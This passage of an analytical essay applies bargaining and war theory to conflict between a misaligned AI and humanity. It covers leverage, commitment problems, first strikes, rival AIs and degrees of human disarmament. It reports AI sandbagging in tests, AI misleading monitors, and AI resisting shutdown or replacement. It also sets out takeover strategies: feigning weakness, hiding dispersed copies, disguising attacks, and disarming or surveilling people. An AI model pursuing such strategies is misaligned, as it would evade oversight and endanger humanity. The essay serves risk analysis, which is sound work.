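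Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much leverage people would need for a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI. The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. Three quantities matter most:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it is helpless alone, and at 1 people add nothing.
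- x_h is the share of the resources that people need in order to be as well off as before AI.
- γ is the harm people can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Take an AI that cares only about its own goal. If it agrees to give people a share x, it produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If there is no deal, it keeps everything but works at productivity θ and suffers the harm, so it produces κ(θ − γ). It prefers the deal if

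x < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is people's leverage. The first part is the AI's need for them, and the second is the damage they can do. κ has dropped out, so greater capability doesn't make the AI less willing to deal if θ and γ stay the same.

Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how many times more productive resources are in human hands than before AI. Before AI, people held all the resources, and x and s were both 1. People are as well off as they were then whenever sx = 1, so the share they need is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes people ten times as productive, they need a tenth of the resources, and x_h = 0.1.

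However, the AI gets people's help only if they receive enough to keep their workforce and institutions going. Suppose this takes no more than the same tenth. Then, if people can't harm the AI, a deal that leaves them better off than before exists only if θ is below 0.9. At θ = 1, such a deal exists only if people can destroy more than 10% of what the AI could produce.

| Independence (θ) | Harm (γ) | Leverage | Can a deal leave people better off than before AI? |
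|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | yes |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | no |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | yes |

In the invented figures for Cotra's milestones, an industry that had just reached adequacy made 5 units without people, compared with 100 with them, so θ was about 0.05. At parity, θ was about 0.4. On this model, people could therefore keep plenty of leverage long after AI became able to survive without them, and lose nearly all of it only as machines approached supremacy.

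A "no" in the table means that people end up worse off than before AI, not that they go extinct. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.05, people could still bargain for nearly 5% of the resources, which would give them about 62% of their former welfare by the model's measure.

Even if people were still worth trading with, they wouldn't necessarily do well. An AI with enough bargaining power would offer them only enough to keep them working or as much as they could get by refusing, whichever was more. If 5% of the resources kept them working and a fight would leave them with even less, they would again end up at 62%. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's quantities. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

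### What the model assumes

The formula shows how much leverage people need, but it doesn't show that they will lose it. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, the harm people can do shrinks relative to its output, people would lose more in a conflict, and the AI's bargaining power grows. The assumption about harm is plausible if people's means of attack stay the same. Sabotage that destroys 12 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that makes 100 and a minor one to an AI that makes 10,000. But a larger industry might have new weak points, such as a single plant that supplies all its chips. The assumption about independence would fail if the economy kept producing new tasks that only people could do.

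Mohseni replies to Smith that comparative advantage shows only that people add something (θ is below 1). To be worth trading with, they must also add more than the share of resources they require. Competition between AIs for human workers could raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ, the whole value of their help. As that value approaches zero, the most any AI would bid for their work does too.

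Not everyone has this leverage, either. If an AI can buy the same help from several groups of people, they undercut one another until none gets more than it would by refusing. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as its supply of computing power. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, that group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population becomes worse off than before AI at a much lower θ. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more in a conflict.

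There seem to be counterexamples in biology, where very unequal partners can stay together for ages. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni replies that the cell still needs them and controls how they reproduce. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. People could perhaps survive as domesticated animals do, on terms set by the AI, but that would be worse than the lasting partnership some people hope for.

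Economic growth could also make people easier to support, which in the model helps them as long as they have some leverage. If AI made people a hundred times as productive, x_h would fall to 0.01, and a good deal would be possible at any θ below 0.99. But at θ = 1, where people have no ability to do harm, an AI that doesn't care about them would only lose resources by supporting them, however little they need. Mohseni adds that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far.

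Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching their resources. The partnership would end, but nobody would be worse off. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, has argued that an AI with a limited goal might well behave this way. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about having enough to consume. People who also want to be able to correct the AI could still lose that ability, because correction threatens even a limited goal.

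Laws might also protect people, but someone has to enforce them. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, the enforcer must be either a constraint built into the AI or a second AI, which would need its own reason to side with people.

If an AI no longer needed people, they could bargain only with their ability to harm it. By Mohseni's definition, that isn't a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if people weren't there. The AI would also have a reason to protect itself. If it could reduce the damage people might do from 12% of its output to 5%, the largest share of resources it would concede to them would also fall from 12% to 5%.

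## Would an AI fight people or bargain with them?

An AI that could do without people's labour might still lose data centres, power stations and copies of itself in a war against them, so it would have a reason to settle, as people would. Saklakov's AI could only comply or seize control, but opponents can also divide up what they would otherwise fight over, and most human disputes end that way. Whether a dispute with an AI would end in a settlement depends on whether the usual causes of failed settlements are present.

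### What a settlement could save

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon writes that the central puzzle about war is that leaders know this beforehand and sometimes fight anyway. If both sides had agreed in advance to the division that the war produced, each would have had the same share without losing what the fighting destroyed. So even if the winner expected to gain more than it would lose, that doesn't explain why the two sides fought.

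Suppose people and an AI both want resources worth 1 in total. Both sides think the AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.1 and people's by 0.2.

By fighting, the AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. People can expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so they prefer any split that gives the AI less than 0.9. Every split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.9 is therefore better for both sides than war. These splits make up the bargaining range. If one side wins with probability p, and war costs it a and its opponent b, the range for its share runs from

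p − a to p + b

Greater strength shifts this range but doesn't close it. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.75, it could demand a little more, but both sides would still prefer some splits to war. The width of the range depends on how large each side's losses from war would be relative to the value it places on the prize. If the AI cared enormously about winning, even the loss of half its data centres would be relatively small, and the range would be narrower.

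Fearon assumes that neither side would rather gamble than take a sure share of the same average value, but an AI might. If its goal needed all of the Earth's energy and it had no use for 90%, it would turn down every split in the range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even then, a lottery would be better for both sides than war. The AI would have the same 0.7 probability of getting everything as in a war, but neither side would suffer the damage of fighting. However, whoever lost the draw could refuse to accept the result and fight after all, so an all-or-nothing goal is dangerous mainly because nobody can enforce the agreement.

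### When each side misjudges the other

The range of splits both sides would accept can vanish if both are too confident. The AI in the example puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and insists on at least 0.6. If people put their own chance at 0.65 instead of 0.3, they expect 0.45 from a war and won't let the AI have more than 0.55, so no split satisfies both.

Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain such wars, because the two sides could share what they know. They don't, because each can get a better deal by misleading the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said its forces were good, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have ruined the plan.

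An AI would have the same trouble. It could prove its strength by showing people a software flaw that let it shut down a power grid, but they would then repair the flaw. It might also prefer to look weak until it was ready to act, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 has already done badly on purpose in some of Apollo Research's tests.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, that whether bargaining can guarantee peace depends on what the two sides don't know about each other. If they know each other's strength but not how much a war would hurt the other, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength. Both sides prefer this split to war, however much or little war would hurt them. In the example, it gives the AI a share of 0.7. If strength is hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when both sides could sign a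 binding treaty. A strong side has to get a larger share than a weak one, or it will fight. But a weak side will then pretend to be strong, unless demanding more carries a risk of war.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI and expects misjudgements to be especially likely. People can't work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Nobody has fought a war of this kind before, biological weapons may not affect software, and even an AI's developers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals.

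Both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein doubts that people and an AI would, partly because an AI may analyse evidence differently and many people may go on thinking of AIs as docile tools. Leaders who believed that would put their own chance of winning at 1 and, in the example, offer the AI no more than 0.2.

Goldstein recommends better tests of what AIs can do, more research into how they work internally, and war games. These should help where misjudgement is the problem, but knowing more can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Germany while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. Developers who learned to read an AI's goals might likewise decide they would rather fight it than give it what it wanted.

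### Promises that a stronger AI could break

A settlement can also fail when the two sides understand each other perfectly. Suppose people and the AI expect to deal with each other for ten periods, with one unit of resources at stake in each. If they fight, the winner takes every remaining unit, and the war itself causes each side the same losses as before. The AI is improving quickly, so its chance of winning is 0.7 in the first period and 0.95 from the second period on.

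If people fight at once, they can expect

10 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.8

If they wait until the second period, a war over the remaining nine units will be worth only

9 × 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.25

From then on, the AI can take nearly everything and leave people with 0.25 in total, because they would do no better by fighting. In the first period, the most it can offer people for peace is that whole unit. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.25, less than half of what they expect from attacking now, so they strike first.

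The AI loses by this too. It expects 10 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 6.9 from the war. If it instead gave people 0.29 of every unit, they would get 2.9 and it would keep 7.1, so both would be better off. But once the AI is stronger, it will gain by breaking a promise to share, and nothing will stop it, which is known as the commitment problem. People attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, even if they don't believe the AI will attack them. Fearon says the same of declining powers in general.

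Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down if the rising side's expected payoff from war would increase over one period by more than peace would save. The AI could expect 6.9 from a war now and 9 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 8.45 from a war in the second period. That is an increase of 1.55, while peace saves only the 0.3 that would be lost in a war.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the AI's chance of winning still reaches 0.95, but in five steps of 0.05. People again expect 2.8 from fighting at once. A war in the second period would now be worth 9 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 2.05 to them, so the AI can keep the peace by giving them 0.75 of the first unit. As the AI gains strength, smaller shares are enough to prevent a war in later periods.

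Goldstein fears that AI will gain strength in jumps. More computing power and data bring fairly predictable improvement overall, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed up progress. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow. In the ten-period case, capping the AI's chance of winning at 0.77 would be enough, since people could then get up to 2.87 by waiting. The AI might welcome such a limit. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to restrict its own new strength if that spares it an attack.

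Step 4 of the argument covers the opposite case, where the AI is ahead and people might catch up by building a rival. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.95 now and will be 0.7 from the second period on. It expects 9.4 from fighting at once. If it waits, people can give it all of the first unit, but after that they need only match what it could get from a war, which is 9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 6.2. Waiting therefore gives it a total of 7.2, so it attacks. A sincere promise not to build the rival would prevent the attack only if the AI believed people would keep the promise once they could break it.

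### Concessions that change who is stronger

In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. Finland refused, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war although both clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon uses this case to show why countries may refuse even small concessions that would make their opponent stronger.

Goldstein thinks an off switch would raise the same problem, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. People also become weaker if they let an AI improve itself. Baliga and Sjöström describe a related danger, which they call Ethelred's trap after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. If wealth brings military strength, paying an enemy to stay peaceful makes it more dangerous. Giving an AI computing power in exchange for peace would have the same effect.

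Goldstein seems too pessimistic in arguing that self-improvement allows no obvious compromise because even a limited amount shifts power somewhat. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's, in which two sides bargain over territory that adds to their military strength. They never fight if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. War requires a jump in the odds, which has to be large in Powell's version of the model. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession would have to change the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Accepting one master switch for every copy of an AI might change them that much. But the AI could instead accept separate switches for a hundred data centres, a few at a time, and see how people used them.

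### Fear of a surprise attack

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

A first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements that will last. Suppose the AI in the first example would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first, and 0.5 if people did. It expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from attacking first, so it needs at least that much to hold back. People expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from attacking first, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.7, and no split satisfies both sides. If attacking first gave half the advantage, any split that gave the AI between 0.7 and 0.8 would keep the peace.

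Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Surprise might matter more in a war with an AI, because people could cut the power to its data centres without warning, and it could hide copies of itself before they tried.

Fear can also spread among parties that would prefer peace. In what Baliga and Sjöström call the Hobbesian trap, a few parties would attack no matter what, and nobody can tell which ones. Those who lose little by attacking strike first to be safe. This gives more reluctant parties a reason to strike too, and under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking. Even if only one AI in twenty were bent on war, the other nineteen would know that people might have reason to treat them as enemies too.

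*War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (Totschnig, 2025) describes a similar situation, in which a general AI and humanity are vulnerable to each other and could end up in all-out war. Totschnig says writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat. This is unfair to Bostrom, who named people as potential threats in 2012.

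Totschnig also argues that attempts to keep an AI under control could bring about the catastrophe they aim to prevent. This seems more likely if the controls threaten the AI but leave it able to fight back, because it then has a reason to attack while it still can. Controls that leave it unable to attack make war less likely.

Even a stable truce takes resources to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". An AI might make a similar calculation. If guarding its power stations against people took 1% of its output, guarding them for 200 years would take two years' output. A patient AI that was sure of winning might prefer a war that used up less than that.

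### Could the two sides limit a war?

If war breaks out, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein contrasts limited war with total war, in which each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. If people lost a total war, they would be disarmed, whether or not the AI went on to kill them. Goldstein illustrates the choice with the following payoffs, labelled here for people and an AI, with people's first.

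| | AI limits the war | AI wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| People limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| People wage total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

This is a Stag Hunt, so each side does best to match the other. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often settle on the same limits without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls such obvious stopping places focal points. They tend to work when both sides have similar things to lose. For example, a country may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own.

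A war with an AI would lack many of these stopping places. The AI might have no civilians for people to spare in exchange for it sparing theirs. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so people couldn't attack it without killing other people. Distance wouldn't protect the two sides from each other the way an ocean protects two countries. Tit for tat would also be hard, because neither side could easily tell which of its actions matched what the other had done.

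However, an AI would have chip plants, power stations and data centres to lose, and one of Goldstein's remedies is to threaten such assets. People could publish a list of which computing cluster they would destroy for each city the AI attacked. This adapts a Cold War idea of the physicist Leo Szilard. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, whose border could be a place for a conflict to stop.

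Fearon doubts that two parties would get stuck in a Stag Hunt, since talking should solve the problem if coordination were the only difficulty. People and an AI could talk, but each side would have less reason to believe the other if it thought the other might be hiding its strength or planning a surprise.

### Would trade make peace worth keeping?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law, which treats an AI as its developer's property, pushes people and AIs towards war. If an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives governments more reason to shut it down. They model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. These invented payoffs illustrate it, again with people's payoffs listed first.

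| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side's payoff is 1 higher if it attacks than if it keeps the peace, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think that giving it a right not to be shut down would probably fail too, though it sounds more promising. People cannot show that they will keep respecting the right as AIs become more capable. The right also helps the AI only by making people correspondingly worse off, so in many cases no version of it would give both sides enough reason not to attack.

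Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of smaller bargains, and a war would end all of them.

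Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it from 3 to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so keeping the peace is now better if the other side does too. If the other side is going to attack, though, attacking is still better. Trade has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. If trade added 6 instead of 2, a 17% chance would be enough. Valuable trade can therefore make peace fairly robust, but fear could still start a war.

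This argument relies on the AI wanting people alive and productive, and would hold even if people had no way to retaliate. Fearon's example of gunslingers who can't build trust through repeated meetings doesn't refute it, because a gunslinger, unlike a trading partner, gains nothing from the other's survival.

Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them from fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary. Goldstein was more open to them in the earlier paper, and suggested that making AIs citizens of democracies or founding a democratic AI state might help, because democracies almost never fight one another.

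AIs might use their earnings to gain power. Salib and Goldstein consider this less likely than it might seem, because the rights that let AIs earn money also give them more reason to keep the peace. In the ten-period case, however, people attack because the AI is about to become much stronger. If trade made it stronger sooner, people might attack before the profits gave either side a reason not to.

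*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes going further and giving each AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist. People could not lawfully take these away, just as they cannot lawfully take someone's organs. This would be a very large concession to an AI that might be misaligned, because people would give up their main means of stopping it. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would keep such a contract partly because it would protect them from one another. But AIs could get that protection from an agreement among themselves that left people out.

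### Could an AI prove that it will keep a promise?

Courts would matter less if an AI could show that it couldn't break its word. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make commitments that people can't. For example, an AI might adopt a new goal through further training, and others might confirm the change by examining its internal workings.

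If the AI could prove that it would hand over 0.29 of every unit however strong it became, people would have no reason to strike first, which would solve the ten-period case. Current tools fall well short of providing such proof, since Mythos 5 could mislead even one of Anthropic's newer monitors.

DiGiovanni models bargaining between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Each commits to a program, a rule that sets its demands based on what it learns about the other's rule. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. Rules like this are more flexible than a fixed demand, but they can still clash. If Alice insists on half and Bob insists on 70%, each carries out its fallback plan, which might be war. In this model, that can happen even though every commitment is fully credible and neither AI has private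 information.

Being able to make firm commitments can therefore cause wars as well as prevent them. Baliga and Sjöström repeat Schelling's example of two people haggling by post. Each sends a binding final offer before the other's has arrived, and if the offers don't match, there is no sale. An AI might avoid finding out what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing first.

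These methods also do little for people's promises, which are the subject of step 4. A new government can drop its predecessor's policy, and nobody can examine humanity's internal workings. When an introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* appeared on a forum, a commenter raised the related objection that neither people nor AIs were likely to act as one party. Goldstein's model requires only that enough AIs act together to rival a state, and it can cover a civil war as well as a war between states. But division makes promises harder to keep, because a single country or company could build the rival that everyone else had promised not to build. Powell adds that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in power.

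The same doubt would affect much smaller deals with misaligned AIs. DiGiovanni suggests, for example, that AIs might bargain over pay for their work and for commitments not to sabotage alignment. Suppose a fairly weak AI thinks it has a 1% chance of taking over the world's resources and would lose nothing by trying. People offer it 2% of those resources later if it cooperates now. It should accept only if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to keep their promise. A weak AI would settle for a small share, but it could do little to make people hand that share over once it had helped them.

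### When people have little to offer

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade can keep the peace only if people have something valuable to offer. They think comparative advantage could keep this true for much longer than many expect. But that argument fails if the AI could gain more by taking people's land and energy than by trading with them. Suppose trade with people adds only 0.5 to the AI's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 3.5 to the AI, less than the 4 it would still get from attacking a peaceful humanity.

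The law would be little help against such an AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people can no longer enforce any stable arrangement once general AI surpasses human abilities. Goldstein limits the bargaining analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power and says that bargaining models don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on anthills. Goldstein considers human-level power a wide middle range, but another commenter on the forum introduction disputed this. If AI passes through that range in a year or two, people would have very little time to set up the courts, treaties and trade that these remedies need.

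The model still applies when the AI is much stronger, but people then do badly. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.999, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.001 and people's by 0.2. The AI would accept any share above 0.998, so people could get at most 0.002. But war would be so bad for people that they would rather hand over everything than fight, and an AI that knew this would not need to offer them even 0.002.

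## Why would peace after a conflict require people to be disarmed?

The loser of a war usually gives up some land or money but keeps an army, so the winner lives with the risk of another war. According to step 5, a misaligned AI that no longer needed people would not accept that risk, and would take away their ability to stop, damage or replace it. Whether it would have good reason to do so depends on what people could still do to it after losing, and on whether it could protect itself in some other way.

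### What people could still do to a stronger AI

The simplest attack on the AI is to cut off its electricity. Grid operators can shut off power to a data centre from a control room, and other people can bring down the lines that feed it. This stops working once the AI has its own generators in places it can defend.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky points out that if AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could also attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. He therefore expects hostile AIs to look for a headquarters where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies might own the site on paper, making it hard for the authorities to spot. The AIs could also go underground or spread themselves over many sites, including companies that don't know what their machines are doing.

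To attack an AI with copies all over the world, people would need a weapon with the same reach. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied three options that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice. It could set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics over a wide area. It could also shut down the internet worldwide, or deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. The first two would also do great harm to people, since hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries depend on the grids and networks under attack. An AI with its own shielded power supply might survive better than people would.

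Nuclear weapons could also hit the AI's sites directly. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, enough to threaten an AI that runs in a few hundred large data centres but not one that runs in a million small ones. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine factories copying themselves across shallow sea floors, and a copy of the AI in a solar-powered trailer in a desert.

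Most of these attacks need people to organise, often across borders, and they would first have to agree on who the enemy was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who was behind the attack to shape the international response. An AI that could make its attacks look like another country's might keep its opponents from uniting for some time.

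Finally, people could build a second powerful AI.

### Why a rival AI matters most

Soares and Yudkowsky give this last threat more weight than the others, partly because of its timing. An AI can strengthen its power supply and hide its copies at its own pace, but it can't control when another laboratory will finish building a competitor. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls preventing such a competitor an urgent goal, and suggests that a young AI might act before it was ready in order to meet that deadline.

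A rival could also do more lasting damage than a nuclear attack. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year. A nuclear attack that destroyed half of it would set the AI back one year. If a rival became strong enough to demand half of all resources, the first AI would lose half of everything it could ever have had, even if the two never fought. If they did fight and the rival won, the first AI would be left with nothing.

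Many of the AI's other advantages would also shrink against a second superintelligence. The AI might beat people because it can find software flaws they miss or plan faster than they can react, but the other superintelligence might find the same flaws and plan just as fast.

A rival would still have to catch up. If people started ten years behind and the first AI's industry had doubled every year, that industry would already be about a thousand times its original size. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant argued that an AI with far more computing power wouldn't need to stop people from building computers, because it could easily defeat any AI they trained on them. Another was less sure, because nobody has seen a fight between minds of such different abilities. A hundred soldiers would barely affect an army of a billion, but we don't know whether a small AI would be equally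 harmless to a large one.

The threat therefore seems most serious soon after the first AI breaks away, when other developers might be only months behind. Carrying it out would also be dangerous for people. If they had just lost control of one AI, they would probably have no better way to control the next, which might make a deal with the first that left them out. But even then the first AI would lose a share of the resources, so it would still want to stop people from building another.

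### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a war with an AI ends with people still armed, and their leaders promise never to attack it again or build a rival. Even if they mean it, they can't bind their successors, so the AI would still face some risk every year.

If the chance of a successful strike is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% yearly chance comes to 63% over a century. The table shows what happens with smaller risks and other lengths of time.

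| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Removing most of people's weapons may not help the AI much. If people had five independent ways to strike, each with a 1% chance of success per year, the chance of at least one successful strike over a century would be 99%. Removing four of them would lower it only to 63%. So even one surviving capability may worry the AI, and an AI that plans for thousands of years might conclude that it will be safe only when people can't strike at all.

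However, the calculation applies only to strikes that would destroy the AI or end its control. If people could do no more than occasionally black out one data centre in a hundred, the AI could accept the damage as a routine loss, as a shop does with theft.

It also assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If the risk started at 1% and halved each year as the AI grew stronger, the total would never exceed 2%. Disarming people carries a risk too, because they might respond with all the weapons they have. If the attempt had a 5% chance of provoking a fatal attack, the AI would do better to accept a total risk of 2% than to disarm people, but disarming them would be the safer choice if the total risk were 63%.

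So the argument is strongest if people can keep pace with the AI. They couldn't do that for long with bombs and power cuts, but they might with the help of a rival AI.

### How disarmament could replace a promise

Handing over the means of attack can be more convincing than promising not to use them. If a government gave up its country's chip plants, its successors couldn't build a rival AI until they replaced the plants. If rebuilding took ten years and the AI could see the construction sites, it would have plenty of time to respond.

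On this view, the AI would be fairly safe even if people kept some means of resistance, as long as they could regain the dangerous ones only slowly and in plain sight. This table lists degrees of disarmament, and each row adds to the one above it.

| Degree | What the AI controls | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | nuclear arsenals, missiles, military networks | cut power, sabotage sites, build a rival |
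| Chips | chip plants, large data centres, existing stocks of AI chips | cut power, sabotage sites, do research in secret |
| Infrastructure | power grids, communications, major factories | sabotage by hand, organise in person, do research in secret |
| Constant surveillance | what people say and do, with machines ready to step in | very little, unless the surveillance fails |

People have already proposed using controls like those in the second row on other people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends tracking AI chips and securing the weights of powerful models to keep both away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. Neither measure requires monitoring ordinary people in their homes.

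The claim that the AI would "fully" disarm people is much stronger. An AI that controlled the weapons and chips would have removed most of people's current ability to harm it. To disarm them fully, it would also have to stop them from regaining that ability. Knowledge makes this difficult, because people could learn how to make chips from books or from engineers who remember how. The AI would have to keep watching people for as long as they had the knowledge and the freedom to use it.

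An AI might not consider constant surveillance worth the trouble. If control of weapons and chips cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.01%, the risk over a century would fall from 63% to about 1%. Surveillance could remove at most the remaining 1%. An AI that cared about the next million years might still want it, because even a yearly risk of 0.01% becomes a near certainty over that time. But if the AI expected to become much stronger within a few decades, it could settle for controlling weapons and chips.

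### Could the AI be safe without disarming anyone?

Countries that can't disarm their enemies often rely on deterrence, and an AI could too. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that an AI headquarters might gain enough destructive power and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. Deterrence would work better against governments, which have cities and armies to lose, than against a small group that thought it could build a rival AI without anyone noticing.

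The AI could try to make governments responsible for such groups. It might announce that any country where someone built a powerful AI would lose its largest power stations. Governments would then have a strong reason to watch their own researchers, and people would keep their weapons. But the AI would have to know where a hidden project was, and it would have to rely on every government being both competent and afraid. If this arrangement had a 1% chance of failing each year, the AI would again face a 63% risk over a century.

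A second option is to build defences that can survive anything people might do. Goldstein imagines AIs raising money for their own police forces, which would protect them from rogue people and rogue AIs and might eventually resist small states. Combined with hidden and scattered sites, such defences might be enough against bombs and sabotage. Soares doubts they would be enough against a rival AI, and argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart is probably easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure withstand whatever superintelligence they build next. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that an AI might be so far ahead that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, but adds that this may be impossible if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against.

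The AI could also leave Earth. Missiles built to hit targets on Earth couldn't reach factories in the asteroid belt, and a later rival might be unable to catch an AI that had started to spread through space. Leaving would protect the AI's future better than any treaty. But it would have to build the rockets and the first factories on Earth, within reach of people's weapons, so it would be most vulnerable while preparing to leave. It would also have to do without Earth's resources or come back for them.

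The most promising alternative is to police only AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. An AI that enforced similar rules could remove the threat it feared most and leave people with their farms, hospitals and governments, and perhaps most of their weapons.

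Such rules would get harder to enforce over time. Suppose building a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, which would fit in a basement. The AI would have to track ever smaller groups of chips and eventually individual researchers, so a policy that began with monitoring a few large data centres could end up as constant surveillance. The AI could slow the fall in the number of chips needed by banning research into better methods, but that would mean watching researchers from the start.

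Enforcement also requires power over those who refuse to comply. If a country with nuclear weapons decided to build a rival anyway, the AI would have to persuade it, deter it or disarm it. Policing only AI development is therefore a real alternative to full disarmament, but it would probably still require some disarmament. At a minimum, the AI would need control over advanced chips and some protection from the armies of anyone who wanted the chips back.

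### Guarding people or killing them

Soares gives a different reason to doubt that an AI would settle for policing people. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that killing people for spare parts sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a superintelligence, especially since they would try to subvert the monitoring.

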